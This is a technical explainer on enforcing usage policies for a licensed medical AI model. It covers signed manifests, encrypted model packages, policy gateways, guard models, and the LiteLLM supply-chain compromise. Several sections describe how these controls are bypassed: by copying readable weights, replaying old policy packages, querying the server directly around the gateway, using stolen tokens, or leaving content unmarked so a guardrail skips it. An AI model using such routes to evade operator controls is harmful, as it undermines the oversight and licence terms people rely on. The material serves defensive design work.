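| R1 | Application name and version | Evidence of the program's identity beyond its own report | Nothing |
| R2 | Whether the machine is on the approved list | Evidence of which machine is running the model | Nothing |
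| R3 | Whether the user is a pharmacist | A genuine login and a current staff directory | Whether a question or answer contains a dose calculation |
| R4 | Nothing, as written | The text, and preferably who is reading it | The whole rule |
| R5 | Whether the licence is active | Prompt news of a revocation | Nothing |

The hospital can enforce more of R3 without error by moving dose calculations into a separate form with fields such as the drug and the patient's weight. The enforcement point can detect and block submissions of this form, so its role check can be exact. Detecting a dose in an ordinary written answer still requires judging the text, so that part of R3 will probably have an error rate similar to R4's.

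Strict rules can be enforced exactly, but only as written, so any mistake in a written rule is enforced too. *Tether* (2026), which presents a policy engine for monitoring AI agents, describes writing such policies as tedious and error-prone. Its test policy has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. To check a policy, *Tether* uses a language model either to write a proof that the policy has a stated safety property or to suggest a sequence of allowed actions that violates the property. The proof assistant Lean then checks any proof. *Tether* proves seven such properties of its test policy, for every starting state and every finite sequence of allowed actions. The company could ask for a similar proof that no sequence of allowed steps loads the model once the recorded licence status is "revoked". This would catch a forgotten exception in the rules, but not an out-of-date licence record.

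## Binding a policy to a model file

Even a policy backed by proofs has no effect on a copy of the model distributed without it. The company's policy is in one file and the weights are in another, and ordinary software loads the weights without opening the policy. Binding a policy to a model means adding a cryptographic link that shows the two belong together.

The idea of binding a policy to a file began with personal data. In the early 2000s, researchers proposed sticky policies, rules that stay attached to data, so that a business's privacy promises to its customers would still hold when their data moved to another department or company. *Sticky Policies An Approach for Privacy Management across Multiple Parties* (2021) describes a version in which the sender encrypts the data and attaches the policy. The recipient has to ask a trust authority for the key. The authority interprets the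 policy, releases the key if the policy allows it, and logs the request.

*Styx* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that under such schemes, once a recipient has decrypted the data, the owner no longer controls how the recipient uses it or what they make from it. Both problems are serious for models, because anyone with readable weights can make new models from them.

### Metadata beside the file

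The weakest way to attach a policy is to put a statement next to the weights. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, publishers describe a model in a model card and add a licence label that software can read. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 17.8% of the top 500 models had custom licences with rules on acceptable use. Another 3.4%, Google's Gemma models, had a separate use policy. The company could publish R1 to R5 in the same way, but nothing would make the hospital's software read them.

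Copying only the weight file leaves the label behind. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers removed restrictive clauses by relicensing under permissive terms. A follow-up, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Licences written for machine learning, some of which forbid uses such as surveillance, survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of 321 applications that used the code-writing model StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 did not keep its licence category.

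These figures describe labels, and a missing label doesn't prove a breach, because a model's terms can still apply inside an application that has a different licence. The follow-up also covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Still, software that reads only the application's label would miss the model's restrictions.

### A signed manifest

A signature makes tampering with the policy detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value. Changing even one bit of the file changes the value, and constructing a second file with the same value is impractical. The signer signs the hash values with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

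OpenSSF Model Signing is a format for doing this with AI models, from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its parts. A publisher produces a signature as follows:

1. Compute a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into fragments for the model).
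2. List each file's path with its hash. This list is the manifest.
3. Sign the whole list once.
4. Save the list and the signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.

One signature covers the whole list because a model consists of several files. If each file had its own signature, someone could combine genuine weights from one release with a genuine configuration from another, and every signature would still be valid.

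To verify a model, the recipient checks the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends verifying right after download and again just before loading. The recipient must also decide whose signature to accept, because a stranger's signature can be mathematically valid too. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its Granite models, therefore has users name the IBM identity they expect. Publishers who sign through Sigstore, a public signing service, also leave an entry in a log that nobody can erase. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a publisher who watches the log can notice signatures made in its name without its knowledge.

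The company can bind its policy to the model by placing the policy file in the model's folder before signing. The manifest then lists hashes for both the policy and the weights. If a hospital administrator changes the minimum version in R1 from 12 to 9, the policy file no longer matches its hash. If the administrator also updates the hash in the manifest, signature verification fails. The format also reserves a section for further statements about a model. This section could hold a policy directly, but Maruseac and colleagues list software support for it as future work.

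A successful verification proves that the files match what the holder of the signing key signed. CoSAI makes clear that it doesn't show that the model performs well or treats people fairly. The manifest may also contain a false statement, such as a test score the model never achieved, in which case the signature only establishes who made the statement.

A valid signature doesn't enforce the policy either. The hospital's software can load the weights without verifying anything. Even software that does verify may skip the policy, because the manifest lets a recipient verify the files it uses and ignore the rest. This is convenient when a folder holds the same model in several formats, but a program that checks only the weights won't detect that the policy is missing.

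Publishers have so far adopted model signing faster than operators have adopted signature checking. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still had to set up signature checks manually for the models their servers downloaded.

### An encrypted package

Encryption can prevent software from using the weights unless the policy is intact. Samsung's Knox ML Model Protection did this on the company's mobile devices. Samsung introduced the product in 2021 and, according to *End of support Knox ML Model Protection*, discontinued it with Android 15. The design is still a useful example because Samsung documented it in detail.

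A developer gave Samsung's packaging tool the model, a package version number and a policy. The policy listed the applications allowed to use the model, each by package name, developer key and minimum version. For R1, with an invented name, the entry would contain:

```
package name:     org.hospital.ward
developer key:    hash of the developer's signing certificate
minimum version:  12
```

The tool then produced an encrypted package with four keys.

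| Key | Where it came from | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Origin key | A Samsung server gave the private part to devices that passed attestation; the packaging tool contained the public part | Protected the root key |
| Root key | The tool generated it at random for each package | Produced the decryption and validation keys |
| Decryption key | Derived from the root key | Encrypted and decrypted the weights |
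| Validation key | Derived from the root key | Protected the metadata, including the policy |

The tool derived two of the keys with HMAC, a hash function that also takes a secret key, so that only someone with the key can compute the result. Both derivations used the root key and a random value called a salt, but each used a different constant:

K_decryption = HMAC(K_root; salt, constant 1)

K_validation = HMAC(K_root; salt, constant 2)

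The metadata contained the policy, the model's identifier and version, and a reference to the origin key. The tool computed an authentication code over all of it:

code = HMAC(K_validation; metadata)

Finally, the tool encrypted the root key with the public part of the origin key and put the result in the package. Only a device with the private part could recover the root key, so a developer could leave the package on a public server.

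Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model* describes how a device opened it. In the hospital's case, the steps would have been:

1. The ward application asks the Knox service on a tablet to load the model.
2. The service compares the application's name, developer key and version with the policy.
3. The service asks for the decryption key from a small program in TrustZone, an isolated area of the tablet's processor.
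4. That program recovers the root key, derives the validation key and recomputes the authentication code. If the result differs from the code in the package, it refuses.
5. If the codes match, the program derives the decryption key and returns it to the service, which decrypts the weights and loads them.

The developer key largely solves R1's problem with altered copies that report a false version number. Android applications carry their developer's signature, and anyone who alters one has to sign it again. Someone without the original developer's private key would have to use a different key, so the altered copy would fail the comparison. But if the hospital develops the ward application itself, it holds that private key and can sign any program as version 12. The company should therefore list a key that the hospital doesn't control.

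### Swapping the policy

Suppose the hospital's administrator wants a test program to load the model and adds the program to the policy inside the package. This changes the metadata, so the code that the TrustZone program computes no longer matches the stored one, and the TrustZone program doesn't release the decryption key. The administrator can't compute a new code without the validation key, which comes from the root key, and the administrator can't decrypt the root key.

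A more sophisticated attacker could use the packaging tool to build a new package with a permissive policy, then paste in the company's encrypted weights. The new package has its own root key, so its authentication code is valid. But the decryption key is derived from the same root key, so it doesn't match the key that encrypted the company's weights, and the attacker can't decrypt them.

Under this design, anyone with the tool could make a valid package, so the authentication code showed that a policy and a model belonged together but not who had published them. A company that wanted to prove authorship would also have needed to sign the package.

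Samsung acknowledged that an application on the list could send the model any question. The package could therefore enforce R1, but R3 would have needed a check inside the ward application. The protection also depended on more than TrustZone, because the Knox service held the decryption key and readable weights could remain in a graphics processor's memory for some time after a session ended. Samsung removed the interface from Android 15, so a hospital that upgraded its tablets to that version could no longer have opened its licensed package.

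### Plain copies and old policies

Any binding fails once someone obtains readable weights, because that person can save the weights as a new file with no manifest or policy. A hospital can protect itself from tampered downloads by refusing to run unsigned models, but this doesn't stop anyone else from running a copy without the policy.

Someone can also bypass the current policy without forging anything, by loading an old one. Suppose the company first sent the hospital a trial package that admitted version 9 of the ward application, then replaced it with one that requires version 12. An administrator who kept the trial package can still load it with version 9. The old policy matches its old authentication code, so every check passes. A signed manifest has the same weakness, since its signature stays valid after the publisher issues a newer manifest.

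According to Samsung's *Knox ML Encryption Tool*, Samsung's packages had version numbers, but a version number prevents such a replay only if it is checked against the lowest acceptable version. The device could store that minimum where the administrator cannot lower it, or it could check with the company's server at every load. With a stored minimum, the device still accepts the old package until an update raises the minimum, while a server check means a ward tablet needs a network connection to load the model. Revocation under R5 presents the same choice.

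### Derivatives and their hashes

Hashes detect every change to a file, including legitimate ones. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, merging combines the weights of two or more models, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Each produces a file with a new hash, so the original model's signature no longer applies. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every such step requires hashing and signing again. CoSAI recommends that whoever makes the new model sign it and link that signature to the original model's, so that the signatures form a chain.

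The new signature identifies who made the derivative, but it doesn't show that the derivative came from the signed parent. Someone could insert a hidden flaw during quantization and then sign the result. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied whether outsiders can rule this out by repeating the quantization and comparing the files bit for bit. Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, 198 had usable weight files. None of the 198 recorded enough about the software build to allow a proper check. For 148 of them, the source weights and any calibration data appeared to be available, so the missing build record was the only obstacle.

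Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories. They reproduced only one from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing details, the precision used for each group of weights and a compiler setting, seven of the eight matched exactly on a common type of processor. The compiler setting determines whether the processor computes a × b + c with one rounding or two. This difference can change the scale that the software picks for a block of weights, and therefore the numbers it stores. Fixing the setting had no measurable effect on the quality of the one model they tested.

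Under one proposal, whoever quantizes a model would sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion: the hash of the source weights, the settings, the calibration data, the build environment and the remaining components, such as the tokenizer. Anyone could then repeat the conversion and compare the result. If the company's policy were among those components, the hospital could confirm that a smaller version of the medical model came from the licensed weights and kept the licensed rules. But repeating the conversion cannot reveal a flaw already in the source weights. Fine-tuning would be much harder to check this way, because an outsider would have to repeat the training with the same data, and a hospital that trained on patient records could not hand them over.

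### Passing rules on to derivatives

The licence must define what counts as a derivative before software can pass rules on to one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* lists candidates beyond fine-tuned copies, including the model's outputs and other models trained on those outputs. Even a clear duty to pass the terms on may have little effect. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement, yet *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that licences generally change from restrictive to permissive as people on Hugging Face build on each other's models.

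Some proposals record what a model was built from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is best known for manifests, which are signed records of where photographs and videos come from. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends manifests to models. The manifest of a fine-tuned model lists the base model and training dataset as "ingredients", with links and hashes. So does the manifest of an adapter, a small add-on that changes a base model's behaviour and cannot run without it. A manifest can also state whether others may use the model or its outputs to train further models. A hospital could use these records to find the base model's policy, but it would still have to work out which rules apply to the derivative.

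In *On Durable Data Usage Policies across AI Model Supply Chain*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that every dataset and model should have its own policy, and that software should compute each derivative's policy from those of its inputs and from the step that produced it. They suggest building on a unification of existing policy languages, including ODRL. For instance, a publisher could put an ODRL rule against commercial training into a dataset's Croissant file, a description of the dataset that machine learning software can read. A training program could then check the rule and copy it to the resulting model. The rule would still be metadata beside a file, so a developer could delete it. The proposal is a short position paper and doesn't implement the whole chain. The 2025 audit by Jewitt and colleagues includes a working prototype of one part, which encodes almost 200 licence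 clauses and could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts found in applications.

Styx, a system by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, enforces inheritance instead of recording it. It encrypts each dataset or model together with its policy and decrypts them only inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that hardware isolates from the machine's operator. The program that uses the data runs in a sandbox there and cannot write output until a policy engine approves it.

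In the worked example, three hospitals contribute 100, 50 and 50 records to train a cancer model. Hospital A's policy limits its records to at most 60% of the training data, while B's limit is 30% and C's is 40%. With all the records loaded, the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, and training can begin. If somebody leaves out C's records, A's share rises to 66.7% and B's to 33.3%, so the engine denies access.

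The finished model has its own policy, which allows only the three hospitals to use it. The policy also requires any fine-tuned version to keep every existing rule, but allows it to add more. Hospital A can therefore fine-tune the model on private data and add a rule that only A may use the result. If A instead adds a rule admitting a fourth hospital, E, the old rule still excludes E. If A deletes the old rule, Styx does not output the new model.

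This works because a request must satisfy every rule, so an added rule can only reduce what the policy allows. In Cedar, where an extra permit can widen access, the company would have to write the inherited limits as forbid rules and make every derivative keep them. Merging models can make the inherited policies too strict. If one parent is reserved for hospital A and the other for hospital B, nobody is allowed to use the merged model.

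In tests with a small breast cancer classifier, fetching a key for the first time took about 135 milliseconds, almost all of it for attestation, and evaluating the policies on the training data took about 2 milliseconds. Programs were about 2.2 times slower on average when they ran entirely inside the sandbox, but only about 3% slower when they handed the heavy computation to a trusted library outside it. Styx cannot yet enforce policies inside GPUs, so a large language model under its control would have to run on CPUs, which are much slower.

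## External guards built on policy engines

A policy bound to a model file still needs software that applies it to each request. For a model that answers over a network, that software is usually a gateway, a server that receives requests, checks each one with a policy engine and forwards only those the engine allows. Whoever runs the gateway can change its rules without modifying the model.

### One request through a gateway

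Suppose the hospital runs its copy of the medical model on an inference server behind a gateway. Amina, the pharmacist, fills in and sends the dose form in the ward application.

1. The gateway authenticates her. When Amina logged in, the hospital's identity service gave her application a token, a short signed record of who she is and when the record expires. The gateway checks the signature and the expiry time. This works only if the service's signing key is secret and nobody else has Amina's token.
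2. The gateway collects attributes. Her role comes from the token or the staff directory, the application's version from the application's own credential, and the licence status from the company. The hospital has to trust each source to be both correct and recent.
3. The policy engine evaluates R3 and R5 and returns "allow". The gateway has to know that the reply came from the real engine, since an impostor could approve everything. The hospital also has to trust whoever can edit the policy.
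4. The gateway forwards the request to the inference server with a credential of its own. It must send exactly what the engine evaluated, because a change to the drug or the patient's weight at this point would make the approval cover a different question. The server must refuse anyone who lacks the gateway's credential.
5. The gateway checks the answer before releasing it. R4 needs a guard that judges meaning, which the next section covers, and the hospital has to accept that guard's errors.
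6. The gateway writes a log entry with the user, the decision and the version of the policy that produced it. The entry is good evidence only if the people it describes cannot edit it. The company, for instance, has little reason to rely on a log that only the hospital's administrators keep.

The policy decision itself takes very little time. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Performance* gives a budget of about 1 millisecond for uses that need fast decisions and describes a restricted part of Rego designed to meet it. A July 2026 tutorial from Quarkus, a framework for Java applications, compiles a Rego policy into a module that runs inside the application and reports that decisions take under a millisecond. Both figures exclude directory lookups and network calls to a separate engine. The tutorial's policy searches prompts for suspicious phrases and calls a language model when the result is unclear.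 That call commonly takes seconds, and the only one the tutorial logs took 74 seconds with the model running locally.

Checking answers can cause a more noticeable delay, because chat applications usually display text while the model is still generating it. On Amazon's gateway, a program that checked answers used to receive the whole answer, so users saw nothing until the model had finished. AWS has since added a way to stream answers through such programs. A program that checks an answer in pieces cannot withdraw the pieces a user has already read, so a hospital that wants to keep dose information from nurses should still hold the full answer until it has been checked.

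### The MLCommons blueprint

In the request above, the gateway gathers the facts. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI*, which the industry consortium MLCommons led with contributors from Google, Intel, NVIDIA and others, gives that job to the user. The user gathers evidence, takes it to a policy engine and receives an approval to show at the gate. The design has four main parts:

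- Evidence sources supply proof, such as a designated person's signature, a payment receipt or attestation from trusted hardware.
- The policy engine runs policy objects, which are small programs that asset owners write to check the evidence for their data or models.
- A capability package is the approval that a policy object issues for a certain operation on a certain asset.
- Guardians act on these packages. An asset guardian is the gate in front of a dataset or model. An operation guardian is an environment that performs the operation itself, such as a trusted execution environment or a machine run by an organisation that everyone involved trusts.

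In the blueprint's main example, a hospital shares a dataset. A researcher who wants to download it needs signatures from designated people and a receipt for a fee. The policy object verifies the signatures, checks that a trusted payment service issued the receipt for the right amount, and confirms that both name the same person. It then issues a package containing that person's identity. The data guardian checks that the package came from the right policy object and sends the dataset through a secure channel to the identity in the package.

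Later the hospital decides that the data may go only to a trusted execution environment. The researcher must now also submit an attestation token, and the policy object writes the hardware's identity into the package instead of the researcher's. The data guardian still opens a channel to whatever identity the package contains. Because the guardian never stored the rule, the hospital has changed who can receive the data without reconfiguring the guardian.

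R3 fits this design well. The staff directory signs a statement that Amina is a pharmacist. The policy object verifies the statement and issues a package that lets her request dose calculations. The model's guardian checks the package's issuer and the permitted operation, and needs no information about job titles. If the hospital later requires a recent dosing course, the policy object also requires a signed certificate, but the guardian does not change.

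A cap of twenty dose calculations per shift would be different, because Amina makes the calculations after she receives her package, so something at the gate has to count them. The package could include the cap, but a guardian without code for counting could not enforce it. Separating the decision from the gate therefore makes it easy to change who qualifies, but a new kind of limit on each use may still require new software at the gate.

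For R5, the company would keep the weights behind its own asset guardian and treat the hospital's approved machine as an operation guardian. To load the model, the hospital would present a signed licence record and attestation from the machine. When the company revokes the licence, the policy object stops issuing packages, but the hospital may still have an old one. The design sets no expiry time for packages, and in the blueprint's second example researchers reuse one package for several requests. The company would have to add an expiry time or give the guardian a list of withdrawn packages. Refusing a new load does not affect weights already in the machine's memory, so the operation guardian also needs a separate instruction to stop.

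Whoever controls the policy engine can approve anything. The blueprint describes this as a serious problem in an open marketplace, where there may be no operator that all participants trust. It proposes running policy objects inside trusted execution environments and recording the results on a distributed ledger, a log that many machines maintain jointly. Those machines check the environment's attestation before they accept a result. For one company and one hospital with a contract, a single engine run by the company would probably be enough. The blueprint describes an architecture and reports no measurements, so the delay the ledger would add to each approval is unknown.

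### Gates in commercial and research systems

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway, part of its AgentCore product, that can stand in front of both models and the tools that AI agents call. AWS's *Inference targets* explains that applications log in to the gateway, which logs in to the model providers on their behalf. The gateway's rules are Cedar policies, and once an administrator attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks everything that no policy permits. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release of this policy feature in March 2026.

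The hospital could not reuse its existing Cedar rules unchanged. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule can read the claims in a user's login token and the inputs of a request, but policy writers cannot define their own types. R3 would have to test whether the token lists the role "pharmacist" instead of looking for Amina in a group. R5 is harder to adapt because the resource is always the gateway, and there is no separate model with a licence record to read. The hospital's identity service could add the licence status to every token, or an administrator could add a policy that forbids all use once the company revokes the licence.

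Claims in a signed token deserve more trust than the inputs of a tool call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that a language model cannot alter the claims but writes the inputs itself. If an AI assistant fills in the dose form for Amina, it may enter the wrong age and so get past a rule that allows only doses for adults, but its mistakes cannot affect a rule on her role. The gateway also leaves out of its tool list any tool that the policies would always deny, so the dose calculator need not appear in the list for a nurse's assistant.

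Administrators can run a new policy in log-only mode, in which the engine evaluates it alongside the active policies but, according to AWS, doesn't enforce it. The hospital could test the dosing-course requirement this way for a week to see which pharmacists would lose access. An administrator would then need to activate the requirement for it to take effect.

Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, tested the gateway with content checks, which AWS calls guardrails. When one rule covered two model providers, the gateway refused every request to one of them, even harmless ones, because the engine could not find an attribute it needed. Separate rules for the two providers fixed this. A rule to suppress answers containing email addresses worked on complete answers but blocked all streamed ones. Both failures were refusals, which are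 inconvenient on a ward but don't break the licence.

Jinno's setup also needed a policy that permits everything, because the gateway would otherwise have blocked ordinary requests along with violent ones. Such a policy is reasonable for testing a content filter. At the hospital, it would cancel R3, because a nurse's dose request would match the general permit and no rule would forbid it.

AWS can also enforce a content check without a gateway, through the identity policies that determine what each account may do. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a policy condition that names a required guardrail. The model service rejects any call that doesn't specify that guardrail, so an application can't avoid the check by calling the service directly. Administrators still have to include the condition, and callers under a policy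 that lacks it can skip the guardrail. Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* offers an automated test for such policies.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes how a central administrator can set one guardrail for every account in an organisation. The administrator can have it check the whole prompt or only the parts that callers mark. Checking only the marked parts saves processing but lets a caller leave dangerous content unmarked, so AWS recommends checking the whole prompt where callers may mark content wrongly. If the guardrail identifier is incorrect, the safeguards are not enforced and the models cannot be used, so administrators should test the setting from an ordinary account.

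Research hospitals use another kind of gate in federated learning, where several institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. *A Technical Policy Blueprint* describes how NVIDIA's federated learning software, FLARE, gives each site its own policy files. These specify who may perform which actions, how much of the site's computing resources a job may use and how the site protects sensitive information. The FLARE program at the site applies them when a job runs, so each hospital can refuse a job that its partners accept. Because the site's administrator writes the files, they protect the hospital from outside researchers but would not protect a model's owner from the hospital.

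### Requests that avoid the gateway

AWS states that its policies apply to tool traffic routed through the gateway, and every external guard has some version of this limit. Operators usually block direct queries to the inference server by letting only the gateway connect to it and storing the server's credential only on the gateway. A programmer who finds the server's address then cannot use it. The hospital should test this from an ordinary workstation, because a forgotten test server or maintenance account can make direct queries possible again.

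An attacker with a stolen credential doesn't need to bypass the gateway. If someone copies Amina's token, the signature is valid, the role is right and the policy engine correctly returns "allow". Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen one, and binding a token to one device makes a copy useless elsewhere. Theft does more damage when the token has broad permissions. A token that lets the ward application ask any question on behalf of any user would give a thief every pharmacist's access, while Amina's own token gives only hers.

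Attributes can be wrong even when nothing has been stolen. The pharmacy may share one login between shifts, or the ward application may label a dose calculation as an ordinary question. The policy engine will not detect these errors, but the log can help reveal them afterwards, for example if it shows Amina's login in use for thirty hours without a break.

### Permissions that outlive their withdrawal

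A gateway may store decisions and reuse them, because asking the engine and the directory about every message takes time and makes the gateway dependent on both. The stored decision can then be out of date. Other copies of the same fact add to the delay. If D is the longest time before the directory records a change, T the lifetime of a token that contains the user's role, and C the time for which the gateway reuses a decision, then the longest delay is:

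delay = D + T + C

For example, let D be 15 minutes, T 60 minutes and C 5 minutes. At noon Amina moves to a job without dose rights. The directory records the move at 12:15, but just before that she received a new token, which lists her as a pharmacist until 13:15. Just before the token expires, she asks for a dose, and the gateway stores the approval under her name. Her next token has the right role, but the gateway reuses the stored approval until 13:20. Her old access lasts 80 minutes too long, although every component works as designed.

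In this example, removing the cache saves only five minutes. The hospital would save much more time by leaving roles out of tokens and looking them up for each request, or by having the directory notify the gateway of changes so that it can discard old tokens and decisions. However, if every request requires a role lookup, a directory failure stops all dose calculations.

The same sum applies to R5, with the company's licence record replacing the directory. Here the hospital also has a motive to keep the old answer. If it runs the gateway, it can ignore the revocation notice or keep answers cached for longer. The company can therefore rely on this form of R5 only if it controls both the gateway and the model's server.

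### The LiteLLM compromise

A gateway that logs in to model providers for all its users holds the keys for all of them. The LiteLLM project provides a gateway and a widely used Python package for calling different AI services. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of the package on PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that both versions had malicious code in the gateway's server file. The code searched the machine for secrets, including cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, where applications often keep their keys for AI services. It then sent them to a web domain that resembled the project's own.

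Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, trace the attack in *Security Townhall Updates* to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its releases. They list three causes. LiteLLM had not pinned the scanner to a specific version, so it picked up a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing new versions, which the attackers used to upload the altered packages.

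LiteLLM states that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure should be more reliable because PyPI runs the servers that delivered the files. The report also estimates that 40% to 50% of installations automatically took the newest version. Users of LiteLLM's official gateway container were unaffected because the container specifies the exact version of each package.

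Later estimates of the damage are less certain. According to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, the security firm Hudson Rock found an archive of 433,909 stolen files, including 118,829 sets of data from automated build machines linked to 2,488 business domains. Another firm, CloudSEK, estimates that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. The pipeline figure is almost identical to the number of files in the archive, so it may be too high.

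A thief with a stolen provider key can call the AI service directly, bypassing the owner's gateway. An attacker who controls the gateway can read patients' questions, skip the policy engine and falsify the log. Every package the gateway loads is therefore part of the security mechanism in Anderson's sense and would have to meet the reference monitor's requirements. A program assembled from many outside packages, each with its own updates, is hard to test completely.

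LiteLLM has since begun to separate its build steps, replace permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones and sign its containers. PyPI advises developers to record the hash of every package they install and to wait a few days before accepting new releases. The waiting period would have protected against this attack, which PyPI stopped within hours, but it can delay urgent security fixes unless developers exempt them. The hospital can reduce the harm from a future compromise by making the gateway's keys expire quickly and work only from its own network address.

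### When someone copies the weights

Even a secure gateway cannot control a copy of the weights that runs elsewhere. The hospital's administrator can make such a copy because the inference server must be able to read the weight file. Changing a rule or revoking the hospital's licence has no effect on that copy.

If the company kept the only copy on its own servers, R5 would take effect as soon as the company stopped answering requests, but patient data would have to leave the building.

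## External guards that use a language model to judge requests

R4, and the part of R3 that depends on recognising a dose calculation, require judging what a text means. For such rules, operators usually replace the policy engine with a guard model. No guard can always be right about some of these rules, so the practical questions are how often a guard errs, whether it tends to block too much or allow too much, and what it costs to run.

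### From policy text to a verdict

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that anyone can download and run, in October 2025. It takes a written policy and a text, and returns a verdict on the text. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria for each verdict, and a few examples close to the boundary. For R4, the company might write:

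```
INSTRUCTIONS
Judge the answer below. Return only JSON with two fields:
"violation" (0 or 1) and "rule" ("R4.a", "R4.b" or null).

DEFINITIONS
"Help": information that makes self-harm easier or more dangerous.

VIOLATES (1)
R4.a  Gives help to a reader who may intend self-harm.
R4.b  Encourages self-harm.

SAFE (0)
Advice on treating an overdose, if the reader is a clinician.
Crisis support and prevention material.

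EXAMPLES
(four to six short answers near the boundary, with labels)
```

A check on one answer then has three steps:

1. The gateway puts the policy in the guard's system prompt. It puts the question, the model's answer and the reader's role, taken from the hospital's login, in the user message.
2. The guard generates some reasoning and then the JSON.
3. Ordinary software reads the "violation" field. The gateway releases the answer on 0 and blocks it on 1. If the software finds neither, there is no verdict, and the gateway needs a separate rule for that case.

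OpenAI suggests keeping a policy to 400–600 tokens (word fragments), avoiding words such as "generally", and stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. The guard's reasoning can help a human reviewer, but OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that it may contain invented material that doesn't reflect the supplied policy. A logged explanation is therefore weak evidence of why the guard blocked a request.

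### Fixed lists of harms and policies written by the operator

Earlier guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, classify text by a list of harms that their developers chose before training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is never given the policy itself. It learns from thousands of labelled examples what the labellers considered unsafe, so a change of policy means more labelling and retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the company only edits the policy's text. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. A trained classifier may well suit R4, because self-harm is a common category, but no standard list has a category for doses that a nurse may not receive.

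A guard that accepts any policy may not follow the one it is given. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took texts that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which made the texts acceptable. Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict to "safe" for 64% of them, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built for custom policies, did so for only 36%. Its accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the researchers changed only the order of the rules. A hospital that deletes a rule from such a guard's policy should therefore test whether the guard still applies it.

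Exceptions make the task much harder. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty and tested whether models could name exactly the rules each conversation broke.

| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
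| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The scoring is strict. A typical conversation broke about six rules, and a model that named five of them got no credit, but a gateway only has to detect whether any rule was broken. Still, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard handled exceptions far better when it judged one rule at a time and was given the relevant parts of the policy. For R4, the company could ask the guard about encouragement and practical help separately, and state the clinician exception only where it applies, though each extra question requires another call to the guard.

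### Does the verdict follow the permission?

Jing and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, to test whether guards respond to permission or just to the kind of operation. Each of the fifty scenarios in its first part keeps the operation and policy the same and varies only the evidence of permission across four cases, two lawful and two forbidden. For instance, a refund is lawful while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. A guard that always blocks refunds, or always allows them, gets half the cases wrong.

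Three security specialists labelled the 200 cases independently. They agreed on 186 and settled the rest by discussion. When a guard allowed an operation, the test system carried it out in a local environment and checked the resulting balances, records or files.

The researchers tested eight guard configurations on 160 of the cases, half of them forbidden. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard judged all 160 correctly, as did Qwen3.5-27B, a general model that reasoned before answering. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed list of harms, allowed every permitted operation but also 72 of the forbidden ones, because the text of an unauthorised refund contains nothing harmful. It would also fail to enforce R3, because a dose request reads the same whether a pharmacist or a nurse sends it.

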